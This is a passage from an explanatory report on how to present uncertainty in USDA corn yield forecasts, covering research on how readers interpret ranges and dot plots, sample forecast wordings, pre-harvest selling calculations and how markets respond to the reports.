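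This is the strongest evidence for using ranges, although the task was easier than most crop decisions. The players had one clear threshold, known costs and many chances to learn. A ministry deciding on imports gets one outcome a year and may not know its costs. Taylor and colleagues similarly conclude from this line of research that non-experts use uncertainty well when the forecast makes clear how that uncertainty relates to the threshold they care about.

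*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

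That is reassuring for a forecaster considering adding a range, but the experiments used estimates of existing facts, and readers may react differently to forecasts. Some studies that Taylor and colleagues reviewed found that people trust wide ranges less, while others found the reverse. A survey that measures trust after a single reading also can't show how trust changes when a forecast turns out badly wrong, and a forecaster who gave only a single number then has more to explain.

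### Dots and error bars

A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot, so readers can estimate a probability by counting dots. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested the idea by paying people according to how well they timed their trips to a bus stop. With 50-dot plots, people's decisions earned on average 97 percent of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with no uncertainty display. Cumulative probability curves did nearly as well. Written statements of uncertainty did worse, and their results depended on which probability the text gave.

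Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) compared dot plots with 95 percent ranges and two other displays in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. The displays that helped people judge the size of a difference most accurately did not lead to the best decisions. Marking the average on a display also led people to give the uncertainty slightly less weight. Dot plots are therefore a good choice for readers who have to estimate a chance, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the best chart for every task.

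### Common misreadings

**Readers can mistake the ends of a range for the worst and best cases.** The costliest example is the 1997 Red River flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The National Weather Service had issued its outlook as two flood levels, and people in the city generally didn't realize that the river could rise well above both. It rose several feet above them, and the city suffered major damage. An analysis by Pielke, cited by the National Research Council, found that the actual level was within the forecast's expected error, but nobody had published that error. The city engineer said afterwards, with the benefit of hindsight, that most of the city could have been protected with proper notice. Giving two levels without a probability clearly encouraged people to treat them as limits.

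For the August 2026 corn forecast, the 90 percent range based on USDA's past errors runs from about 172 to 190 bushels per acre. As an easy precaution, the forecast can also state that yields should finish below 172 in about one season in 20.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found in *At Home on the Range?* that people differ widely in how likely they think the values inside a range are. Some assume every value is equally likely, while others imagine a bell curve, with values near the middle most likely. People who were good with numbers were more likely to imagine a bell curve, and so were people who saw a best estimate along with the range. Simple charts also reduced the disagreement.

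The difference can change a decision. Someone who treats every yield in the corn range as equally likely would put the chance of a yield below 175 at more than 20 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 15 percent, and the yield should fall in the middle half of the range, from roughly 176 to 185, about 60 percent of the time. That reader would expect 45 percent.

A best estimate helps readers imagine the right shape for the distribution, but in the experiment by Kale and colleagues, marking the average also drew some attention away from the uncertainty. Yield forecasts should probably still include a best estimate, because readers will otherwise calculate the midpoint themselves, as they did with USDA's price ranges.

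**Reading the range as variation between fields.** A farmer who sees "172 to 190 bushels" may think that poor fields will yield 172 and good ones 190. No experiment seems to have tested this misreading on crop forecasts, but Taylor and colleagues describe a similar one in weather forecasting. When people saw a chart of the uncertainty in a temperature forecast, some thought the ends of the range were the day's low and high.

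Yields vary far more from field to field than the national average does from forecast to forecast. Even USDA's August 2026 statewide forecast for Tennessee, 163 bushels, was below the national range. The sentence that gives the range should therefore include the words "national average yield".

**Misunderstanding what a percentage refers to.** Some people take a 70 percent chance of rain to mean rain for 70 percent of the day. Readers could similarly take "an 80 percent chance of a below-trend yield" to mean that 80 percent of farms will have poor yields, or that the yield will be 80 percent of normal, a disastrous 148 bushels. "Yields fall below trend in 8 out of 10 seasons with a forecast like this one" is longer but harder to misread.

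**Different readings of the same word.** The National Research Council reports that people's interpretations of "possible" cover most of the scale from 0 to 100 percent. Defining each phrase on a fixed scale helps only partly. On the scale Milne and colleagues used, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 percent, but most participants took it to mean more than 50 percent. They also cite earlier research in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe, so "likely" may suggest a higher chance in a famine warning than in a report on a good harvest. Printing the number beside the word reduces the problem, and the Indian farmers preferred that combination.

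### The August 2026 corn forecast in five forms

All five versions below use USDA's forecast of 180.7 bushels per acre and the 5.3-bushel standard deviation of its past August errors, and assume that errors roughly follow a bell curve. The last column is a judgment, because no experiment has compared these wordings on a yield forecast.

| Form | Exact wording | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Number with its usual miss | "We forecast a national average corn yield of 180.7 bushels per acre. Since 1996, our August forecasts have missed the final yield by about 4 bushels on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low." | A farmer or reporter who needs one number and a sense of its accuracy |
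| 90 percent range | "There is a 90 percent chance that the national average corn yield will finish between 172 and 190 bushels per acre. It should finish below 172 in about one season in 20, and above 190 in about one in 20." | An insurer or grain buyer planning for a poor or very large crop |
| 50 and 90 percent ranges | "Our best estimate of the national average corn yield is 180.7 bushels per acre. It is as likely to finish between 177 and 184 as outside those figures. There is a 90 percent chance that it will finish between 172 and 190." | An analyst at a ministry or trading firm who will put the forecast into other calculations |
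| Chance of finishing below trend | "The national average corn yield will probably finish below 185 bushels per acre, the yield expected in a normal season. The chance is about 80 percent, meaning 8 in 10." | Someone whose decision depends on that one threshold |
| Dot plot | "Each dot is one of 20 equally likely results for the national average corn yield. Sixteen of the 20 are below 185 bushels per acre, the yield expected in a normal season." | A mixed audience whose members have different thresholds |

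This is the dot plot that goes with the last wording:

| National average yield, bushels per acre | 20 equally likely results |
|---|---|
| 165 to 170 | ● |
| 170 to 175 | ●● |
| 175 to 180 | ●●●●●● |
| 180 to 185 | ●●●●●●● |
| 185 to 190 | ●●● |
| 190 to 195 | ● |

Giving the forecast with its usual error fits what the Indian farmers and many of the European users asked for. But people may take the usual error, here 4 bushels, as a limit. If errors follow a bell curve, the actual error will be larger than that in about 45 percent of seasons, so an agency that uses this format should also give the largest error on record.

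Giving two ranges together corrects the impression that every yield in a range is equally likely, without needing a chart. The reader can see that the yield is as likely to fall within the middle 7 bushels as outside them. However, this adds a third sentence and brings the total to six numbers, which is too much for a text message, and PxD's results suggest that many farmers would prefer less detail.

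The chance of finishing below trend is the easiest form to act on, but it depends heavily on the choice of trend. The chance is 79 percent with the straight-line trend of 185.0 bushels, but 67 percent with 183, the trend yield USDA used in May. (Ibendahl's 65 percent came from a different model with a higher forecast.) A headline that gives the chance without the trend figure is close to meaningless. This form also doesn't show how far below trend the yield could fall, so a reader worried about a crop failure needs a lower threshold or one of the other forms.

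To make the dot plot, a forecaster divides the forecast distribution into 20 equally likely parts and puts a dot at the middle of each. Readers can then count the dots below any threshold they choose. For example, three of the 20 dots are below 175, so the chance of a yield that low is about 15 percent. Steps of 5 percentage points are fine enough for a record of 30 seasons.

For readers who are comfortable with graphs, a curve giving the chance of exceeding each yield serves the same purpose. Rivington and Wallach (2014), in *Communication strategy, including design of tools for more effective communication of uncertainty*, suggest these curves for crop models because the curves are simple to calculate. The forecaster sorts $n$ simulated yields from highest to lowest and gives the $m$-th one an exceedance probability of $m/(n+1)$. Cumulative curves did nearly as well as dots in the bus experiment,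 which also gives this format some support.

An agency could test its wording instead of relying on judgment. It could send each of two wordings to a randomly chosen group of subscribers and ask questions that have right answers, such as how often the yield should finish below 172, and whether the range describes one national figure or many fields. If one wording raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 75 percent, about 150 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Ideally, the test would also include a decision with a known cost, because someone can answer both questions correctly and still not know what to do with the forecast.

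## What a forecast range changes in market decisions

A farmer who sells corn before harvest can calculate in dollars what a mistake would cost. Futures already let farmers and buyers fix a price months ahead, and the cost of options reflects how far traders expect that price to move. A published yield range is useful to farmers, buyers and traders only if it changes how much they sell, buy or hold.

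### How much corn to sell before harvest

Suppose a farmer expects a yield of 180 bushels per acre, with a standard deviation of 20, and can promise part of the crop to a grain elevator now. The farmer earns 20 cents more for each promised bushel delivered than for one sold at harvest, but has to pay the elevator 60 cents per bushel to cancel any part of the contract the crop can't fill.

The farmer should keep adding bushels until the average gain from one more equals the average loss. If $F(q)$ is the chance that the yield ends below $q$ bushels, that happens when

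$$0.20\,[1-F(q)]=0.60\,F(q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(q)=\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.60}=0.25$$

This is the cost-loss rule applied one bushel at a time. The best amount to promise is the 25th percentile of the yield distribution, which on a bell curve is 180 − 0.674 × 20, or about 166.5 bushels per acre. The more uncertain the yield, the less the farmer should promise:

| Standard deviation | Best amount to promise | Average gain per acre | Average gain from promising 180 |
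|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 173.3 | $33.46 | $32.81 |
| 20 | 166.5 | $30.92 | $29.62 |
| 30 | 159.8 | $28.37 | $26.43 |

With a standard deviation of 20 bushels, promising 166.5 bushels instead of 180 adds only $1.30 an acre, on a crop worth about $810 at $4.50 a bushel. Knowing the uncertainty is worth more when a shortfall is expensive. If each missing bushel cost $1.80, the best amount to promise would be the 10th percentile, about 154 bushels, which would add about $9 an acre compared with promising 180. If a missing bushel cost only 20 cents, the best amount would be 180 bushels however uncertain the yield.

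The 20-bushel standard deviation is for a single farm, and a national range adds little information about that farm's yield. If the farm's yield moves one for one with the national yield, the 5.3-bushel standard deviation of USDA's August errors accounts for about 7 percent of the farm's variance. Doubling that 5.3 bushels would lower the best amount by just over a bushel. Farmers can learn more from their own yield records or from a reliable county range.

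The example also leaves out price risk. Corn prices rise in a national drought, so canceling a contract costs most when the farmer is most likely to be short. If a third of the missing bushels cost $1.80 each and the rest 60 cents, the average would be $1.00, and the best amount to promise would fall to about 161 bushels. A national range does help here, because it shows how likely a widespread shortage is. But prices may also fall before harvest, and a farmer with large loans might promise more than 166.5 bushels to be sure of making the payments. Insurance that pays for lost bushels at the harvest price is another reason to promise more. A farmer can also buy a put option, which sets a minimum price without promising any grain.

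Processors can use the same calculation to decide how much spare supply to arrange. Say an ethanol plant needs 10 million bushels and expects local farmers to sell it exactly that much, with a standard deviation of 1 million. Each bushel it reserves from another region costs 20 cents if it goes unused, and each bushel it is short costs 60 cents. The plant should reserve about 670,000 bushels, or half as many if the standard deviation is half as large. It could get that standard deviation from a forecast range for the surrounding counties, but not from futures prices, which depend mainly on national and world supplies.

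### A small crop error becomes a large stocks error

Corn prices depend heavily on ending stocks, which are so small compared with the crop that a modest production error becomes a large percentage error in stocks. Isengildina Massa, Karali and Irwin report in *What Do We Know About the Accuracy and Impact of USDA Reports* that a 1 percent overestimate of production in May has been associated with about a 4 percent overestimate of corn stocks. Their review covers more than 80 studies and was funded by the National Corn Growers Association.

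In August 2026, USDA forecast a crop of 16,013 million bushels and stocks of 1,653 million. One percent of that crop is 160 million bushels, or almost 10 percent of the stocks. The effect is usually smaller than that because people use less corn when the crop is small and prices rise. If use absorbs a share $a$ of the error in production $P$, the error in stocks $S$ is

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S}=(1-a)\,\frac{P}{S}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

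In November 2026, for example, USDA cut its production forecast by 141 million bushels (0.9 percent) and its stocks forecast by 91 million (4.9 percent), according to EconoTimes. It also cut expected exports and feed use by 25 million bushels each, which offset about 35 percent of the production cut.

The nine-in-ten yield range for August 2026 was 9 bushels, or 5 percent, either side of the forecast. On a fixed harvested area, it implies these ranges for stocks:

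| Share of the crop error that use absorbs | Change in stocks for a 1 percent change in the crop | Stocks range, million bushels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 860 to 2,450 |
| 35 percent, as in November 2026 | 6.3% | 1,130 to 2,170 |
| 59 percent, which matches the May record | 4.0% | 1,320 to 1,980 |

Even the narrowest of these ranges extends 20 percent either side of the forecast, and it includes only yield error. Between August and November, USDA's production forecast fell by 120 million bushels while its stocks forecast rose by 105 million. Changes to other parts of the forecast, such as use and the corn carried over from the previous year, therefore added about 225 million bushels to stocks. A trader who wants a stocks range needs the record of past stocks errors as well as a yield range.

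Analysts' guesses before the August report had the same pattern. In DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Releases August Crop Production, WASDE Reports* (2026), production guesses spanned 380 million bushels, or 2.4 percent of their average, and guesses for 2026/27 stocks spanned 386 million bushels, or 22 percent of their average.

### How USDA reports affect prices

Prices respond to USDA's forecasts even though private firms publish their own. Arnade, Hoffman and Effland (2021) measured this response in *The Impact of Public Information on Commodity Market Performance*, a study for USDA's Economic Research Service. They used daily prices from 1999 to 2017 for December corn futures, which traders treat as a forecast of the harvest price, and fitted a separate model for each month from May to October. The main input was the change in USDA's production forecast since the previous month, included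 only for the day of the report and the next three days.

Higher forecasts usually lowered the price. In most months, a 10 percent larger upward revision by USDA lowered the price by a further 0.2 to 0.4 percent, and the effect was larger in September and October. These effects are modest, but the model measures only what USDA added to the weather reports and private forecasts traders had already seen.

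Arnade and colleagues then estimated what prices would have been without the production forecasts. After the May report, futures prices differed from the October harvest price by an average of 22.6 percent, compared with an estimated 23.6 percent without the report. The estimated improvement was about 4 percentage points in June, almost none in July, 1.1 in August and 3.6 in September. The June figure is hard to believe because USDA seldom changes its forecast between May and June, and a few unusual years could have produced it. The comparison also relies on the model because USDA issued reports in nearly all of these months, leaving few months without reports to compare.

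Implied volatility, the size of the price swings that option prices imply, fell after about 70 percent of WASDE reports from 1985 to 2002, according to a 2008 study that Isengildina Massa and colleagues review. When the report came out together with new crop production figures, the average fall was 1.1 percentage points for corn and 1.5 for soybeans. For other WASDE reports, it was 0.3. If corn costs $4.50 and implied volatility is 30 percent a year, the price four months later has about a two-in-three chance of being within 78 cents of $4.50. A fall of 1.1 points in implied volatility narrows that range to about 75 cents either side.

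Some of this fall would occur whatever the report contained. Options cost more before a scheduled report because traders expect a price jump that day, and the extra cost disappears afterward. Still, traders would not expect a jump if the reports contained nothing new. In October 2013, when a government shutdown stopped the report, volatility did not follow its usual pattern, and hedging with options probably cost more than it would have with a report. This evidence covers only one month, but it is consistent with the other results.

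The review also cites a simulation of the corn market in which the WASDE corn forecasts were worth $301 million, or 0.55 percent of the value of the market. Production forecasts alone were worth $299 million. The values of the forecasts' separate parts overlap, so they can't be added together.

### The value of the range itself

None of these studies tests the effect of publishing a yield range. They compare prices before and after USDA releases a new number, or with and without the report. They also can't separate the effect of USDA's past-error tables from the effect of the number, because the two always appear together.

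The nearest evidence comes from Arnade and colleagues, who tested whether the size of USDA's recent errors changed the market's response to its forecasts. They averaged the errors of the previous three years, giving the most weight to the latest. After years with large August errors, the effect of the August forecast on the opening price fell by more than half, from −0.045 to −0.019 on their scale. The influence of past errors was otherwise small. Traders therefore seem to discount USDA's August forecast when it has recently been wrong, even without a published range. Three seasons are a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy, so if traders do rely on such a short record, a range based on 20 years of errors could stop them from overreacting to one bad August.

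The effect on the market also depends on how USDA calculates the range. Trading firms can already work out a range from the past-error table, so publishing one should hardly move prices. A range that widened or narrowed with the season could give traders new information. If USDA judged from its field counts that this year's yield was unusually hard to predict, publishing that would probably raise option prices, even if the point forecast had not changed. Traders would gain most from a range that changed in this way, provided it was calibrated.

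USDA could test the effect of a range by publishing one with its forecast for one crop but not another, then comparing the changes in implied volatility and in farmers' advance sales. USDA stopped publishing price ranges in 2019, which offers a rougher test. But those ranges had no stated probability, so any change after their removal would be weak evidence about the effect of a calibrated yield range.

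### Why analysts' guesses do not make a range

Readers without an official range may use the spread of analysts' guesses instead. Before the August 2026 report, guesses for corn production ran from 15,780 to 16,160 million bushels, a spread of 380 million, and USDA's figure of 16,013 million fell inside it. The nine-in-ten production range based on USDA's 20-year record of August errors is much wider, at about 2,080 million bushels.

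The analysts were guessing what USDA would publish that week, which is easier than predicting the harvest. Their yield guesses ranged from 180.5 to 184.8 bushels per acre. Given the usual error in USDA's August forecast, the final yield should fall within that range only about 30 percent of the time. Each additional analyst's guess can also widen the range but never narrow it.

Analysts also see the same weather and crop ratings, so their estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. USDA's August figure for corn stocks at the end of the 2025/26 marketing year was 1,945 million bushels, lower than every analyst's estimate. In October 2026, analysts expected an average yield of 177.6 bushels per acre, but USDA raised its forecast by 2.7 bushels to 181.2. Corn futures fell nearly 6 percent before closing 4 percent lower at $4.80½, according to Morningstar's *Corn Futures Fall After USDA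 Projects Larger U.S. Crop* (2026). Investment funds had bet heavily on higher prices, and their selling made the fall worse.

The 2.7-bushel change in the October report was ordinary, though one market commentator called the report "shocking". The standard deviation of USDA's yield errors is 4.5 bushels in September and 3.0 in October. If USDA makes full use of the evidence each month, the revision from September to October should have a standard deviation of √(4.5² − 3.0²), or about 3.4 bushels. A trader who plans to hold a position for a few days needs a range for the next revision more than a range for the final yield. Anyone can calculate that range from USDA's old forecasts.

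A wide spread among analysts' forecasts suggests that a WASDE report may greatly reduce market uncertainty, even though the ends of that spread have no probability attached. Isengildina Massa and colleagues cite a study in which implied volatility fell more after WASDE reports when analysts had disagreed more beforehand.

### The gap between Pro Farmer and USDA

The Pro Farmer tour's August 2026 forecast of 173.2 bushels per acre was 7.5 bushels below USDA's. Gradner (2026), in *Does a Big Pro Farmer Crop Tour Gap Mean a Big WASDE*, compared the two forecasts from 2016 to 2025 and advised against reading much into the gap. That advice counts against treating the two figures as the ends of a range, or the size of the gap as a measure of how wrong USDA might be.

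The tour visits seven states that grow about two-thirds of the corn, and its editors estimate the rest. Its forecast was below USDA's August forecast in nine of the ten years, by an average of 3.5 bushels over all ten, so only about four bushels of the 2026 gap were unusual. The tour's forecasts also averaged 2.3 bushels below the final yield. Adding 2.3 bushels to its 2026 forecast gives about 175.5, which is inside USDA's nine-in-ten range of 172 to 190. USDA's August forecast was more accurate than the tour's over the ten years.

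Gradner also split the years by the size of the August gap. In years with large gaps, the average difference between the tour's figure and USDA's fell from 5.2 bushels in August to 2.8 in October. In years with small gaps, it rose from 2.0 to 2.8. Gradner concludes that the size of the gap does little to predict what follows. But the tour publishes only once, so USDA must have moved its figure by at least 2.4 bushels on average in the years with large gaps. A large gap may therefore be a weak sign that USDA will move towards the tour. With four or five years in each group, either reading could be right.

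The 2026 forecasts so far support Gradner's caution. USDA's October forecast was 8.0 bushels above the tour's figure, a wider gap than in August, and its November forecast was still 6.4 bushels above.

### The market's response in November 2026

On 10 November USDA cut its corn yield forecast from 181.2 to 179.6 bushels per acre. Analysts had expected 180.3 on average, and a customer survey by the brokerage StoneX had pointed to 183.1, according to AgriNews' *Production surprise sparks short-term bullish bump* (2026). The stocks figure was 1,758 million bushels, below the average guess of 1,840 million. EconoTimes reported that December corn rose 11¼ cents to $4.50½ soon after the report. A later price table in Fernández's *Soybean Fund Rises 2.8% as US Cuts Corn Yield* (2026) showed it at $4.48, up 2 percent on the day. The market fell back two days later.

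The yield was 0.7 bushels per acre below the average guess, or about 62 million bushels of corn. That is well within the nine-in-ten range for November forecast errors, which is about 350 million bushels either side. Traders still had reason to react, because the new forecast lowered the best estimate of the crop, and even a small change in that estimate should affect the price. The stocks surprise was also larger in percentage terms, at 4.5 percent. A reader who ignored every revision inside the previous range would miss most of the news in these reports.

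We can't tell how much of the price rise came from the yield, because the same report changed the export forecasts and soybeans rose by 39½ cents that day. The market also moved much more for each bushel of surprise than it did in October, so these two reports give no fixed rule for turning a yield revision into a price change.

### Who would gain from an official range

Supporters of publishing ranges argue that smaller users would gain most. Large trading firms can calculate ranges themselves and employ people to interpret option prices, while a small elevator, a rural lender or a farmer may see only the headline number. Isengildina Massa and colleagues argue that USDA's public forecasts give all market participants a "level playing field", because otherwise those with better information would have an advantage. The same argument applies to information about uncertainty. Because USDA already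 publishes the percentages, printing the range beside the forecast would cost almost nothing.

Opponents can reply that a national range would not improve many small users' decisions. The farmer in the example needs a range for one farm, and the ethanol plant needs one for a few counties. Small users also can't trade fast enough to compete. In a study of corn futures from 2009 to 2012, the strongest price reaction lasted about ten minutes after the market opened. A range might also do harm if readers used it to dismiss real news, as they could have done in November.

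These objections are stronger for trading on the day of a report than for slower decisions, such as how much storage to rent or how much to lend against a crop. A lender who knows that stocks could easily be 20 percent lower or higher than forecast can test whether a borrower would stay solvent at the resulting price. This test requires a range for stocks, which would probably help more small users than a yield range alone.

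Trust also matters, because USDA's forecasts depend on farmers answering its surveys voluntarily. The September 2026 correction shows how easily a small mistake can damage that trust. NASS had used the wrong acreage weights to combine irrigated and unirrigated corn in Kansas and Nebraska, according to The Farmer's Exchange's *Crop Report Revisions Show Why Accuracy Is Needed* (2026). EconoTimes' *USDA Plans AI Check for November Crop Report After Corn Data Error* (2026) reports that the corrected national yield was 178.8 bushels per acre, only 0.3 bushels above the original figure. September forecasts typically miss by about 15 times as much. Yet corn growers questioned whether they could rely on the data, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *After Rare USDA Correction, Corn Growers Question Crop Data Reliability* (2026).

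A printed range would have shown growers how small the mistake was compared with the usual uncertainty in September. It would not have answered their complaint, because USDA could have avoided the mistake, unlike uncertainty about the weather. If USDA had introduced ranges just after the correction, growers might have taken them as an excuse. They would have had less reason to if USDA had already been publishing ranges every month for years.
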